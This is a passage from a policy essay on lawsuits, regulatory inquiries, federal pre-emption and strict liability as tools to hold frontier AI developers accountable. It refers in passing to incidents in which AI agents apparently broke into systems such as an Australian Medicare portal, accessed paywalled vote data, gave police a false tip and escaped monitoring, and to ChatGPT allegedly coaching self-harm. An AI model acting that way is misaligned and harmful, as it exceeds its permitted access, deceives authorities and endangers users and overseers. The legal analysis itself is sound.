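Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote-count data in Georgia.

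Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs such as these groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect civil penalties. The California Supreme Court made the loss easier to show in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation can lose money by diverting its staff to deal with a company's conduct. The defendants will probably still contest whether that happened here.

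Other states have focused on ChatGPT's responses to users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable, which could affect a chief executive far more than a reduced bonus would. Reuters reports that a bipartisan group of eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

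Several attorneys general are also investigating the break-ins. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition that demands more openness from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the state Attorney General's Office. Such coalitions can share the cost of experts.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it usually can't fine them for a first offence. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC could therefore eventually enforce a safety promise with a very large fine, but Facebook's penalty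 came seven years after the order, and AI developers replace their models within months.

The EU has so far only asked questions, through the AI Office's formal requests of 24 August and the Commission's later inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the first stage of a procedure that can lead to a fine. A company can also be fined just for giving a misleading answer, even though a request is not an accusation. Redacted replies like those OpenAI gave California would be riskier in Brussels if officials there judged them incomplete.

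### Whether federal law will override the states

The states have brought the main American cases, so enforcement would change a lot if Congress pre-empted their laws. A president can't pre-empt state laws by executive order. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

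Without a federal statute on frontier AI, the task force needs another argument, such as that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. California can similarly argue that it may set conditions for AI models that companies offer to Californians.

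Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties in exchange for overriding state law, but Congress has only weeks left to pass it, and its two sponsors still disagree about how much state law should survive. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, unlike the federal minimum that Amodei proposed in November.

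Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, a developer would pay $20 million to have much the same work checked ten times. But so far only three states have frontier AI acts, and they are nearly identical. The current burden is small compared with the risk that Congress will remove the states' powers and create a federal office with too few staff to use the powers it is given.

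Pre-emption could also reach further than its supporters intend. Bonta's lawsuit uses general laws, so it might survive the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations. But if the court ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents and report escapes, the company could argue that the order amounted to a new state obligation. Makers of medical devices won a similar argument in 2008, when the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" also blocked many injured patients' lawsuits over FDA-approved devices. Congress could avoid this by stating that consumer-protection and injury claims remain available.

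### Strict liability

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its models cause even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It sets no specific duty, so legislators don't have to know which tests or safeguards work. Suppose $30 million of extra monitoring would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. The developer's expected damages would fall by $50 million, so it would buy the monitoring even if no official told it to. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to prove that a careful developer would have bought the monitoring, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

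Florida's lawsuit includes a strict liability claim, so a court may soon have to decide whether the doctrine applies to a chatbot. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused their loss, which is difficult when a criminal used several models and his own skills.

The threat of damages also weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. He would also let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe too large to compensate. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before anything went wrong, but it would struggle to set premiums because it has no record of past catastrophes.

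Strict liability also does little when an incident causes no measurable loss. Services Australia could perhaps have claimed the cost of testing and repairing its Medicare portal, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It also could not have claimed anything until OpenAI told it that an agent had broken in.
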